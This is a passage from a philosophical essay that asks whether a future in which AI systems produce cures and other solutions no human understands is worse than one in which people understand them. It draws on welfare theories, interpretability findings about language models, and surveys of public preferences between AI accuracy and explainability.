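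The measure also offers some comfort about solutions we may never understand. If a drug had no short explanation, as may be true of the brain cells that Chirimuuta studied, people might never understand it, but they would not be missing a general principle. A law applies to many things, and a person who learns it can use it on all of them. So the AI systems could prevent most of the loss by teaching people the laws, if people could learn them, and leaving the wiring unexplained.

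### Contact with reality

One reason a well-connected set of true beliefs might be good for a person is that understanding puts the mind in contact with the world as it is. The best-known support for this idea is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974.

Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would believe she was writing a great novel, say, or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, even if life in the tank were more pleasant. Hurka thinks the machine leaves out two kinds of contact with reality. Its users have false beliefs, especially about their own place in the world, and they never do what they think they are doing.

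Some of the reluctance to plug in may just be a preference for the life one already has. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, a good number said they would stay. But even if everyone would refuse the machine for Nozick's reasons, the people in the opaque future live in the real world. They have real friends, real drugs cure their tumours, and they know that nobody can explain those drugs.

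If the trouble with the machine is that its users are wrong about their lives, then it gives us a reason to prefer either the understood future or the opaque one to a third, in which AI systems supply satisfying but false explanations of everything. It gives us no reason to prefer the understood future to the opaque one. Kauppinen similarly counts a lack of understanding as the absence of something good, but a false sense of understanding as something bad.

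Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result its user could have brought about herself. It is closer to the opaque future because its results are real. He thought people would still want to live their own lives rather than have a machine live them. But AI systems do the inventing in both futures, so this worry about handing over the work does not favour either.

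The machine example may still favor a future that people understand if contact with reality comes in degrees. In his article on the value of understanding, Grimm distinguishes superficial from deep ways a mind can match the world. A student who accepts on her teacher's word that force equals mass times acceleration has a true belief. Another student sees how the three quantities depend on one another, so she can say what happens to the acceleration if the mass doubles and the force stays the same. Grimm thinks the second student's mind matches the world more deeply, because her thoughts are connected in the same way as the things they are about.

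Grimm illustrates the point with a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept the conclusion of a simple argument. The tortoise grants the premises. It also grants that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and Achilles writes this down in his notebook. It then grants a further statement about all of these, and so on forever, without seeing that the conclusion follows. Grimm asks us to imagine that the notebook is the tortoise's mind, which fills up with truths but never contains the connection between them. AI systems could similarly give doctors in the opaque future a true statement for every patient, such as "people with this mutation need the other drug", and the doctors would know a great deal without seeing why any of it was true.

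This shows that the doctors would be missing part of reality, but not that their lives would be worse for it. Grimm says only that the deeper match is better as far as thinking and believing are concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a comparison by the philosopher Ernest Sosa. Coffee makers aim for great-tasting coffee, and people can rank cups by that standard without supposing that great-tasting coffee is good in itself. Understanding may likewise be the best result of inquiry without being good in itself. Grimm himself finds it easier to doubt that people value the deeper match for its own sake than that they value it for helping them predict and control things.

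Grimm also considers the idea, based on Jonathan Kvanvig's work, that understanding is valuable because it satisfies our natural desire to make sense of things. Once things make sense to us, we can stop inquiring. Grimm points out that a believer in astrology can have this experience too. He thinks people want to actually make sense of the world, not just seem to. He also wonders whether the idea is backwards, since perhaps we want to make sense of things because doing so is good. And if the satisfaction were all that mattered, the future with false explanations would be as good as the future with true ones.

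Hurka's phrase about knowing one's place in the world suggests a better way to use Nozick's machine. Suppose a woman's adoptive parents told her honestly that nobody knows where she was born, and she had a happy childhood and good health. Many people in her position would still want to find out, even if they expected nothing useful from the answer. So a gap in someone's knowledge can matter even without deception, if it concerns where their life comes from. The people in the opaque future have a gap of roughly this kind, because they don't know what keeps them alive. But a birth mother is a person with a history, and few people would feel the same way about a molecule. The example supports wanting to know in outline how one's society works more than wanting to know the chemistry.

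### What hedonists and desire theorists can say

According to Kauppinen, some of the main theories of welfare cannot treat understanding as good in itself. For hedonists, understanding benefits people only by giving them pleasure. Desire theorists think that a life goes well when people get what they want, so for them understanding benefits only those who want it. Kauppinen considers this an objection to both theories, but their defenders can just as easily conclude that understanding isn't good in itself.

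Grimm told the interviewer Richard Marshall that we naturally want to understand what the world is like even if nothing practical comes of it. He gave the example of a 2012 television exchange in which the comedian Stephen Colbert asked the physicist Sean Carroll what people got out of knowing about the Higgs boson, and whether they could now have jet-packs. Carroll answered that they got "the happy feeling that we understand how the universe works." Colbert asked how much it had cost. Grimm thinks the joke works because everyone recognises that such understanding has value in itself. But a hedonist could object that Carroll offered a happy feeling, so the value may lie in the feeling rather than in the understanding.

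A hedonist can also ask when a person in the opaque future is worse off. Two women, one in each future, might have lives that feel the same at every moment because the one in the opaque future has other enjoyments in place of the pleasures of insight. A defender of understanding has to say that her life is worse even though it never feels worse. Kauppinen raises a version of this question about Hurka's view when he asks what a person gains from a rational connection to the world if she would get everything she wants by luck.

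If AI systems gave everyone false explanations that felt as illuminating as true ones, the hedonist would have to say that nobody had lost anything. Many people who don't mind the opaque future would object to a future like that. They could hold the more moderate view that false beliefs are bad but honest ignorance is neutral. This is probably the best position for a sceptic, because it explains why Nozick's machine is repellent without condemning the opaque future.

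Even the moderate view becomes hard to believe when the ignorance is great enough. Kauppinen describes children whom a cult keeps from learning about crucial parts of the world, and he allows that they may be happy and their guru genuinely kind. Suppose also that the guru never lies to them, and that they have no beliefs, true or false, about the world outside. Most people would say that these children lack something good. If so, ignorance without false beliefs is not always neutral, and the sceptic has to argue that not knowing how the drugs work is too small a gap to matter.

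A desire theorist can agree that the children lack something if they would like to see over the wall. This fits much of what people ordinarily think about understanding. A patient who finds chemistry dull misses nothing by not studying her drug, while a curious patient in the opaque future has a wish that nobody can grant. But if people in the opaque future stopped wanting explanations after a few generations, the desire theorist would have to say that their lives had improved, because the frustrated wish was gone. Some desire theorists reply that what counts is what people would want if they knew what they were missing. That is hard to apply to an explanation that no human can follow, since people would have to understand the explanation to know what they were missing.

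### Truths that nobody wants

Some truths seem worthless to everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who measures every grain of sand on a beach, and someone who memorises a foreign phone book without being able to use a telephone. Both gain many true beliefs but seem to be wasting their time. Hurka recalls that Nozick asked him, in a job interview at Harvard, whether it was good in itself to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. Hurka says his answer wasn't as good as it might have been.

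Hurka now thinks that trivial knowledge has some value, but so little that anyone who sets out to acquire it is almost certainly neglecting something better. Others would say that knowledge has no value until it reaches some threshold of significance. Hurka dislikes thresholds because they imply that a large number of truths just below the line are worth less altogether than one truth just above it. On either view, some truths can be well worth knowing.

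Understanding can also be trivial. Grimm gives the example of understanding why a feather fell one way rather than another, and doubts that this is worth more than knowing some profound truth without understanding it. He compares understanding a thing only with merely knowing the corresponding fact, so he can say that understanding the feather's fall is better than just knowing what caused it, though neither matters much.

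The sceptic can best use these examples to argue that human interest, not generality, decides which truths matter. A man may badly want to know why his grandmother left Poland in 1938. The answer concerns one woman and may explain little else, yet he would give up a good deal of physics for it. Hurka can answer that a truth may be good to know for several reasons, and that the man's love for his family, itself a good thing, gives him a special reason to want this one. But then Hurka's measure ranks truths only as items of understanding, not by how much people should care about them. This makes it hard to argue, when comparing the two futures, that someone with no interest in the law about proteins is much worse off without it.

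Trivial truths are a serious problem for anyone who claims that every loss of understanding matters a great deal, but less of a problem for someone who cares mainly about general laws. The wiring of a controller may well be as trivial as the entries in a phone book, but it would be strange to say the same of a law that governed all living cells.

The philosopher Allan Hazlett, in a 2013 book on the value of true belief, raises a different doubt. He argues that accurate beliefs are sometimes bad for the people who hold them. Most people think a little too well of themselves and their friends, and some psychologists have found that these flattering mistakes are associated with being happy and getting on with others. If a good life can include such mistakes, true belief can't be essential to every part of it.

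Hazlett's cases mostly involve beliefs about ourselves and people we love, where the truth can hurt. Being wrong about something like a protein rarely makes anyone happier. His cases also leave open whether the flattered person loses something by being mistaken but gains more in other ways. Still, people want some truths, avoid others and ignore most of them, and Hazlett's cases do count against Aristotle's picture of knowledge as something human beings always want and are always better for having.

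### If we prize understanding because it was useful

A different kind of sceptic tries to explain away our belief that understanding is valuable in itself. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared the pleasure of suddenly seeing an explanation to an orgasm. Just as enjoying sex tends to lead people to have children, she suggests, enjoying explanations tends to lead them to learn how things work. Over many generations, people who enjoyed explanations would have found more food and avoided more dangers, so the pleasure spread. If this is right, we would prize understanding whether or not it had any value beyond its usefulness, and our preference for the understood future would be no evidence that it is better.

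This is a debunking argument, because it explains a belief in a way that has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. People's love of useless subjects isn't enough to refute it. Crowds go to planetariums and natural history museums, although knowing about cosmology and dinosaurs has helped very few people survive. A sceptic will reply that a taste can extend beyond its original use. People like artificial sweeteners, which provide almost no energy, because sugar was once a valuable source of it.

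But the same argument works against nearly everything else people value. Our ancestors enjoyed eating and hated injury because those who did survived, and they would therefore have thought pleasure good and pain bad even if neither had any value in itself. If helping people survive discredits a belief about value, a hedonist who uses this argument against understanding must also give up the belief that pleasure is good in itself. People who resisted control by others probably also kept more of their food and had more say over their children's lives, so the belief that freedom is good in itself is open to the same doubt.

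Unlike defenders of understanding and freedom, hedonists can reply that nobody needs to infer that pleasure is good, because everyone feels its goodness directly when they are enjoying themselves. This argument has some force, but at most it shows that pleasure is good. Hedonists claim that pleasure is the *only* thing good in itself, and nobody feels that directly. Most hedonists also believe that a stranger's pleasure matters, which nobody feels directly either.

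Gopnik's comparison also gives some support to the defenders of understanding. People who use contraception go on enjoying sex, and few of them think they are wrong to value it when it won't lead to children. Where a taste came from doesn't settle what the thing is worth once it no longer serves its old purpose. But the comparison defends the pleasure of explanation better than it defends explanation itself. A false theory can produce the same thrill, so someone who values more than the thrill still has to say why the truth matters.

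The debunking argument is most convincing against a reaction that closely follows usefulness. If someone strongly dislikes the opaque future when she imagines a flood barrier that nobody understands, but hardly minds it when she imagines an equally baffling recipe for ice cream, she is probably still thinking about safety, whatever the thought experiment stipulates. Usefulness explains her reaction less completely if she minds most about the missing law of living cells, even after accepting that it will never cure another patient. Her reaction may still come from an evolved curiosity, but her ability to do arithmetic also comes from an evolved capacity, and that gives her no reason to doubt her sums.

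Ross thought nobody could doubt that, of two otherwise equal universes, the one whose inhabitants understood its laws was better. Hedonists do doubt it, and their position is consistent if they accept that false explanations would serve people as well as true ones. Anyone who rejects that has good reason to agree with Ross. His judgment has little bearing on people who know the laws of nature but cannot follow the wiring of a flood barrier. It has much more bearing on people whose medicines all depend on a law that none of them has learned, even if they know more physics than Ross did and have never been ill.

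## Whether humans must be the ones who understand

In the opaque future, no person knows the law of living cells that the medicines depend on, but the AI systems that designed them may understand it better than any scientist has ever understood anything. This future could contain more understanding than any earlier age, which would count in its favor if understanding is good wherever it occurs.

The understood future still has an advantage, because the same AI systems run it and people there understand things as well. But suppose eight million people in the understood future learn how a drug works. If what matters is the number of minds that understand the drug, the opaque future can catch up by running eight million more copies of an AI system that understands it. If it is enough that somebody understands the drug, the two futures are already equal in this respect. Most people who dislike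 the opaque future would not feel better about it once the copies were running, so they must think it matters that humans understand, and they need to explain why.

### Good for the world, or good for someone

Moore, who proposed the isolation test, asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. If he was right, beauty has impersonal value, meaning it makes the world better without making anyone's life better. Relief from pain, by contrast, is good for the person who feels it.

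Ross's comparison of two universes doesn't show which kind of value understanding has. If understanding is valuable in the way beauty is, it is hard to see why it should matter who has it. But if it is part of a person's welfare, as perfectionists believe, a machine's understanding can't replace her own, just as a neighbour's good health doesn't make her healthy.

This reason for wanting humans to understand doesn't depend on any view about machines. Even if AI systems understood everything, enjoyed it and had excellent lives, a woman who could have understood her drug would still have missed something good, and running more copies of those systems would not give it to her. The reason does assume that understanding makes a life go better apart from any pleasure it brings or desires it satisfies, which hedonists and desire theorists deny.

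This view also limits the complaint, because it implies that a future of solutions no human understands is worse only for people who would otherwise have understood something. Anyone who thinks the total loss is greater than the sum of those people's losses must appeal to something beyond individual lives.

### Humanity as an inquirer

People often think of science as one long human effort, in which today's astronomers still use eclipse records from ancient Babylon. If that effort has value of its own, a future in which no human understands AI-built solutions may be worse because the effort has stalled. This is a separate reason from the loss to individuals only if a group can lose something that none of its members loses, which is doubtful if only individuals can understand. The argument also requires that AI systems don't count as taking part, since otherwise the effort would be going better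 than ever.

It isn't clear that understanding by AI systems alone would be enough. They learned much of what they know from human writing, as students do, so one could regard them as the next generation of researchers. But in Chiang's story the metahumans are the children of ordinary humans, and the editorialist still treats their science as separate from human science, apparently because ordinary people cannot join the conversation. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) welcomes AI into research but accepts that someone must put machine discoveries into a vocabulary that human scientists can understand and value.

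Heidari and Mohseni consider the proposal that AI systems able to generate, explain and criticise scientific claims count as members of the scientific community, in which case their understanding might belong to the community's collective understanding. They reply that understanding which cannot reach human inquirers is not shared among the community's members or passed on to new ones. They also say that communities confer membership and have changed who can hold it before. At present AI systems have no reputations to lose, and nobody can sanction them as colleagues. If future systems could answer for their claims, Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to refuse them membership. They would still want humans to understand, because science serves human ends and "understanding serves those ends only when humans hold it."

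That last claim is about usefulness, and it is true of only some ends. A patient wants to be cured, and an AI system's understanding serves that end well enough. When only machines understand, people lose the ability to predict and contest things for themselves, but the comparison of the two futures has already set aside the dangers of that loss. Heidari and Mohseni also hold that understanding is a cognitive achievement valuable in its own right, but that reason isn't specific to humans. If AI systems can have such achievements, it supports their understanding as much as ours. So Heidari and Mohseni assert that human understanding has a special final value but do not argue for it. They could argue that an achievement is good for whoever achieves it, which is a claim about welfare.

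Their point about passing understanding on does show that there would really be two communities if the human members could never follow what the AI members had learned. Calling them one community would not give humans a share in what the AI members knew.

### Whether AI systems understand

A simpler way to defend the understood future is to deny that AI systems understand anything. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on the language models behind much of current AI, the field "remains deeply divided" on this question.

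Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose to settle it by examination. They include de Regt, who treats understanding as a skill, and they point out that teachers judge whether students understand from their answers, without inspecting their brains. Their test has three kinds of question:

- **What-questions** check whether someone has the relevant facts, such as which protein the cancer drug binds to.
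- **Why-questions** call for an explanation, such as why one patient recovered and another did not.
- **What-if questions** concern changed circumstances, such as what would happen if the protein had a different shape.

What-if questions are the most demanding, because answering them takes a good explanation and a sense of where it stops applying. Experts write the questions, keep the answers off the internet, and can give some questions more weight than others. This gives a score for comparing a person with a machine. Someone who can answer why-questions but not what-if questions has a less developed understanding. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) has since presented 220 what-if questions for language models, with marks for both the reasoning and the final answer.

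AI systems in the opaque future would answer what-if questions very well. They already pick out the five patients in every hundred whom the drug will not help, and doctors can check those predictions. Answers to why-questions are harder to mark, because the examiner has to recognise a good explanation, and nobody in that future could. Barman and colleagues concede that experts cannot always check an answer. They suggest asking machines some questions that scientists have not yet answered, and marking the responses once scientists have. This would not work in the opaque future, because scientists there would never answer those questions.

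Krenn and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, proposed a test under which an AI system has understanding if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. Barman and colleagues object that a machine might understand something but fail to teach it to a poor pupil. They prefer to test the pupil before and after the lessons, much as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero. Krenn and colleagues offer successful teaching only as sufficient evidence of understanding, so an AI system that could teach nobody might still understand, but their test could not show this.

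Good predictions don't prove that an AI system understands. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) describes a language model that reliably sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. It relied partly on actors' names, and changing a name often reversed its verdict. An AI system might design drugs by blind search, as Thompson's program found its circuit, and predict their effects from an enormous store of past results. The opaque future would then contain drugs that neither people nor machines understand.

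Researchers can sometimes tell the difference by looking inside a model. In one experiment that Queloz and Beckmann discuss, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to look for. It answered "visual disturbances". The researchers traced the answer and found that the model had connected the symptoms, as a doctor would, through pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the case notes never named. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of pre-eclampsia, its answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder.

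An even clearer case is a small network that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it only memorised the examples, but with further training it could also do sums it had never seen. It had replaced memorisation with a general method, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats finding such a method as the highest of three levels of understanding, above having concepts and connecting them into facts.

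But these systems can have one ability and lack another that usually accompanies it in people. Another team asked the language model GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and when asked, it agreed that those words do not rhyme. The team called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages. Queloz and Beckmann suspect that the model had some grasp of the rule, but that this grasp did not control what it wrote. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing when it produces its output by correctly applying a sound internal method. So a model might understand how to explain a drug but not how to design one, or the reverse.

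Sceptics think such findings miss the point. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view of Goddu and colleagues that language models produce sophisticated text without a grounded grasp of meaning or truth. The worry goes back to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 compared a system that only connects symbols to other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. This objection is strongest against a program that has only read text. It is weaker against AI systems that run laboratories, treat patients or operate floodgates, because they also receive data on the effects of their actions.

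Sceptics cannot cite the errors of current models against the opaque future either, because its AI systems are as reliable as those in the understood future. They need to show that a system could explain and predict better than any scientist, by sound internal methods, and still not understand. Barman and colleagues see no reason why understanding should require the same mechanisms as a human brain. Consciousness is the most plausible requirement for sceptics to add.

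### Whether it matters that someone is conscious

In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, the philosopher David Bourget argues that to grasp a thought, rather than merely believe it, is to have its content in conscious experience. In his example, a twelve-year-old reads that the sun's volume is 1.3 million times the earth's. She believes it and can calculate with it, but she fully appreciates it only when she sees a scale drawing. Bourget means that the difference in size is now part of her experience, not that she has an "aha" feeling. Her reasoning has hardly improved, so he doubts that grasping a thought consists in being able to draw inferences from it.

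Tara may have gained more ability than Bourget allows, since she could now notice at a glance that a poster of the solar system was badly out of scale. His account also implies that human scientists can only partly grasp thoughts about things like viruses and electrons, because he thinks our conscious experience cannot include them. A chemist who pictures one shape blocking another grasps something of how the cancer drug works. If that is all conscious experience adds, it gives the chemist only a modest advantage over a machine that experiences nothing and can predict how every related molecule would behave.

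Others separate understanding from consciousness completely. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, distinguish the structure of meaning from the experience of it, and argue that genuine understanding needs only the structure. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) imagines a chatbot called Z that passes every test anyone could devise. If understanding depends only on what a system can do, Z understands, whether or not it experiences anything.

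A defender of the understood future can accept this and say that understanding *has value* only when someone is conscious of it. One thing's value could depend on another in this way, as in Hurka's example of pleasure that is good only when a virtuous person feels it. To test the idea, we can imagine a universe that contains only unconscious machines, which work out every law of nature and never affect a living thing. Many people would think it no better than a universe of bare rock, though someone who agrees with Moore about the beautiful world might not.

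This seems a better reason to discount machine understanding than the claim that machines have none. But people still understand things while they are asleep. If only conscious understanding counts, a woman's understanding of her drug is valuable only on the few occasions she thinks about it. One could say instead that it is valuable because she can bring it to mind, but then its value would lie partly in an ability she may never use.

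The argument also depends on the AI systems being unconscious. The description of the opaque future leaves this open, and there is no agreed way to find out. If they are conscious, each of eight million more copies would be another conscious mind that understood the drug, and the opaque future could make up its shortfall. The claim that understanding is good for the person who has it avoids this problem, because someone else's conscious understanding still isn't hers.

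### How many people need to understand

Expecting everyone to understand everything would be unreasonable. If a society depended on 10,000 solutions and each took four hours to learn, one person would need 40,000 hours, or twenty years of full-time study, to learn them all. Heidari and Mohseni do not expect this of every member of a community. They treat understanding as a matter of degree and ask whether a practice increases or reduces the community's understanding.

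Someone who cares only about humanity's continuing inquiry could be satisfied if very few people understood the solutions. If a guild of a thousand specialists understood every solution between them and trained their own successors, but let nobody else learn, the human effort to understand the world would continue. But if understanding is good for the person who has it, only a thousand people would benefit. Opening the guild's library so that eight million people could learn how something worked would benefit 8,000 times as many.

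Most people would want the library open even if the guild had no power over anyone and never misused what it knew. Outsiders who want to learn are missing something they could have with little burden on anyone. This favours letting anyone learn who wishes to, rather than aiming for a particular number of learners. Desire theorists and perfectionists can both accept that. A perfectionist may think that uninterested people would gain from learning too, but compulsory pharmacology lessons would take time and freedom that they could put to better use.

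*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) extends the use of what-if questions from understanding nature to understanding technology, and links different kinds of understanding to different sets of questions. A nurse may need to know what happens if a patient misses a dose of a drug, while its designer wants to know what would happen if the molecule were longer. If no human understood how the drug worked, the nurse could still learn the answers to her own questions from clinical trials. If she became curious about the designer's question, an AI system could predict what the longer molecule would do, but nobody could teach her why.

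## How much understanding is worth against other goods

Even if it is good in itself for people to know why a drug works, they still have to work out how much money or time, or how many lives, they should give up for that knowledge.

Understanding might only break ties between outcomes that are equally good in other ways, so that even the smallest difference in health or happiness counts for more. Or it might trade off against other goods, so that enough health or happiness makes up for a given loss of understanding, and a large gain in understanding makes up for a slight loss of health. On the most demanding view, no amount of other goods makes up for losing understanding. People who hold any of these views can agree that the understood future is better than the opaque one, because the two are otherwise the same.

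### Ten years of waiting

Imagine a disease that kills a million people a year. An AI-built cure is ready today, but no human can explain it. Scientists could instead spend ten years developing an equally effective cure that people would understand. If everyone takes the AI-built cure now, nobody will pay for a second one, and people will never understand the cure they use.

Ten million people would die while we waited for a cure that we understood. Someone who thinks understanding matters only when two options are otherwise equal would use the opaque cure even if the understood one were an hour away, because about 114 people die in an hour.

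Someone who gives understanding a finite value has to work out how long a delay it justifies. Suppose eight million people would learn how the second cure works, and learning it is worth as much to each of them as one extra day of good life. That comes to about 22,000 years of life. If each victim of the disease loses thirty years, it equals about 730 lives, and the disease kills that many in a little over six hours. On these assumptions, people should wait six hours for the cure they could understand, but not a whole day. To justify waiting ten years, the explanation would have to be worth 37.5 years of life to each person who learned it, which is more than each victim loses.

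Later generations could also study the cure, and their small benefits would add up. But if understanding it is worth a day of life to each learner, nearly 14,000 generations of eight million learners would have to study it before their gains matched the loss from the ten million deaths. Someone would very likely find a better or clearer cure in that time.

The priority view resembles Ross's view that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. Yet even someone who cared only about how much people understand should probably use the opaque cure, because people who die also stop understanding things. The ten million would have spent thirty more years learning about their gardens, their children and the history of their towns. The priority view favours waiting only if what matters is that a society understands the particular solutions it lives by. In that case, ten million people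 would die for an explanation that most of the survivors would never read.

A more moderate version gives priority only to avoiding a nearly complete loss of understanding. Perhaps no amount of comfort would make up for a life like that of the children in Kauppinen's cult, who know almost nothing of the world. This version is easier to accept, but a society could reach that condition through a long series of trades that each seemed worth making. The best way to allow for this is to give understanding a finite value that rises as it becomes scarcer. Accepting the first drug that nobody understands would then be a very small loss, but losing the last thing that anybody understands would be a great one.

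The tie-breaking view is hard to accept for the opposite reason. On this view, someone who finishes a difficult book on black holes, although the last chapter gives her a slight headache, is making a mistake about her own good unless her enjoyment makes up for the pain. Anyone who thinks the understanding she gained was worth the headache is giving it more weight than a tie-breaker has.

### Using the cure now and explaining it later

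Now suppose that the first cure is opaque only because nobody has had time to study it, and that scientists could explain it in ten years whether or not patients were taking it. If patients take it today, ten million people live and the explanation comes just as soon, so even someone who gives understanding priority has no reason to wait. The conflict between lives and understanding came from assuming that people had to understand the cure before using it, or would stop trying to understand it afterwards.

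Heidari and Mohseni rely on this point when they answer the objection that human-led research leads to more deaths. Their framework governs which findings count as understood, not which treatments people may use. Doctors can prescribe an AI-found drug that has passed its trials while scientists work out why it works, just as they used general anaesthesia before anyone could explain it. Two of their other replies appeal to danger and to self-determination, which are left out of the comparison of the two futures.

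Heidari and Mohseni admit that explaining results that already work still takes resources away from finding new ones. Suppose AI systems spend 1 per cent of their research capacity on explaining old cures. A new cure that would have taken five years then takes about 18 days longer. If the disease kills a million people a year, about 50,000 die in those 18 days. Heidari and Mohseni say that their reasons for valuing understanding justify using the resources this way, but they don't say how much understanding is worth in its own right. If an explanation is worth a day of life to each of eight million learners, the systems would have to explain about seventy cures to make up for the deaths from that delay.

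Whether explaining old cures delays new ones depends on who does the explaining. While human scientists are still helping to find cures, a chemist who spends a year explaining an old drug may delay a new one. But if AI systems become much better than people at finding cures, her year would barely slow the search, because she would need only the printout of the AI's reasoning, some laboratory time and perhaps an AI tutor. So the objection about lost cures is stronger today than it would be in either of the two futures.

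Under Heidari and Mohseni's rules, people need no special permission to use a finished cure that no one understands yet. Their emergency exception, the "urgent-need track", is for cases where the research itself should skip understanding, for example by leaving both the investigation and its interpretation to AI because a faster result would save many lives. It requires exceptional stakes, an open and democratic decision, and priority for the results in later efforts to understand them.

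That last condition is the hardest to apply. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people every year, so if the number of deaths is the test, the exception may cover a large part of medicine. If only sudden emergencies count, people dying of slow and familiar diseases could fairly object. The democratic decision also takes time, and in the example about 83,000 people would die during each month of debate. A community could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance on what would trigger the track.

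Heidari and Mohseni allow exceptions, so they reject the priority view, and they accept some loss of cures, so they also reject the view that understanding only breaks ties. They must therefore give understanding a limited weight against other goods, though they never say how much. Their order for explaining results also reflects more than the value of understanding for its own sake. They put first the findings whose failure would do harm, those that many others depend on, and those that bear on what a community should pursue. Someone interested only in understanding would start with whatever explained the most, so she would study a general law of living cells before a dangerous but isolated drug.

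### If the explanation never comes

Some cures may have no explanation that a human could follow. If such a cure is the only one, refusing it lets patients die without helping anyone understand it. People who refused it would understand a larger share of the things they relied on, but only because they relied on fewer things.

When an opaque drug works slightly better than one people understand, doctors can prescribe the first while students study the second, so the conflict between understanding and saving lives is smaller than it seems. Suppose a million patients a year would die without treatment, and the opaque drug cures 95 in every 100 of them while the other cures 94. If doctors prescribed the drug people understand, 10,000 more patients would die every year. If they prescribed the opaque one, students would lose only the chance to understand the drug that actually keeps people alive.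 Someone who thinks this loss matters a great deal has to explain why understanding that drug matters so much more than understanding a very similar one.

Mathematicians can be more patient, since a delay in proving a theorem rarely leads to deaths, and the Leiden Declaration asks them to consider that its values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". The mathematician David Bachman objects in *The Leiden Declaration* that more than delay is at stake, because the shortest proof of an important theorem might be ten billion lines long.

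### What people say they would give up

Researchers have asked members of the public to choose between accuracy and explanation, mostly for AI systems that make decisions about people. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 non-experts in the United States and Britain. In one study, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was for each system to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for a system that reviewed parole cases and 2 for one that organised photographs. In samples that matched the American and British populations, the average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when a system shared out something scarce, such as vaccines.

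They answered differently when they had to trade accuracy for explainability. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On a scale where zero meant indifference and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy, 112 people averaged −0.36 and a representative sample of 1,344 Americans averaged −0.32. High stakes and scarcity strengthened the preference for accuracy, although the same conditions had made people rate explanations as more important. In the larger sample, the shift towards accuracy was very small. Nussberger and colleagues point out that they had defined accuracy in terms of avoiding mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

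People who had much longer to think also put accuracy first in medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries, in each of which 18 members of the public spent five days hearing experts and discussing the question. The jurors chose between a fully explained system that was less accurate than human experts, a partly explained one that was equally accurate, and an unexplained one that was more accurate. The unexplained system was chosen by 86 per cent for diagnosing strokes and 92 per cent for matching donated kidneys to patients. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where you need to know that you have won but not the order in which the balls came up. Only 25 per cent chose the unexplained system for recruitment, and 22 per cent for criminal justice. Jurors who wanted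 explanations said these help people improve their prospects and make biases easier to find.

Newer surveys seem to point the other way. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of those who answered the question, 70.2 per cent preferred an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one that nobody could follow. But the question did not specify how much accuracy they would give up, and because the explainable AI was already highly accurate, many may have assumed that it was very little.

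The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) describes a representative British survey in which 62 per cent said that an explanation should always accompany an automated decision. Only 8 per cent thought accuracy was more important. The question was about decisions in general, so people may have been thinking of loans and benefits as much as medicine. Some also wanted humans to make the decisions.

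Even in medicine, how much patients seem to value explainability over accuracy depends on how researchers ask. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, Haggenmüller and colleagues found that skin patients gave explainability 26.6 per cent of the weight in their choices and diagnostic accuracy 20.6 per cent. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary clinic visits for a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when the AI performed better than a specialist than when it performed worse than a general practitioner, the largest effect in the study. But the researchers did not vary explainability, so their result cannot show how people would trade it against accuracy.

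None of this reveals much about whether understanding is valuable in itself, because today's systems make mistakes and people reasonably want explanations to help find them. Nussberger and colleagues infer that people value explanations in their own right, because the ratings stayed high for systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. But even the most accurate of these systems was wrong in one case out of ten, and an explanation may help someone recognise that case. The ratings also fell slightly as accuracy rose, as they would if people wanted explanations partly as a safeguard.

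The preference for accuracy is equally hard to interpret. Someone may think it very good for people to understand how a kidney match works and still think it better that the patient lives. The juries' verdicts on strokes and kidneys count against giving understanding priority, but they are consistent with both other views of its weight. Researchers could learn more by asking people to imagine two cures that are equally safe and always work, only one of which can ever be explained. They could then ask how many hours of delay people would accept to get the explainable one, and whether the answer would change if people knew they would never read the explanation.

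### When there are no practical problems left

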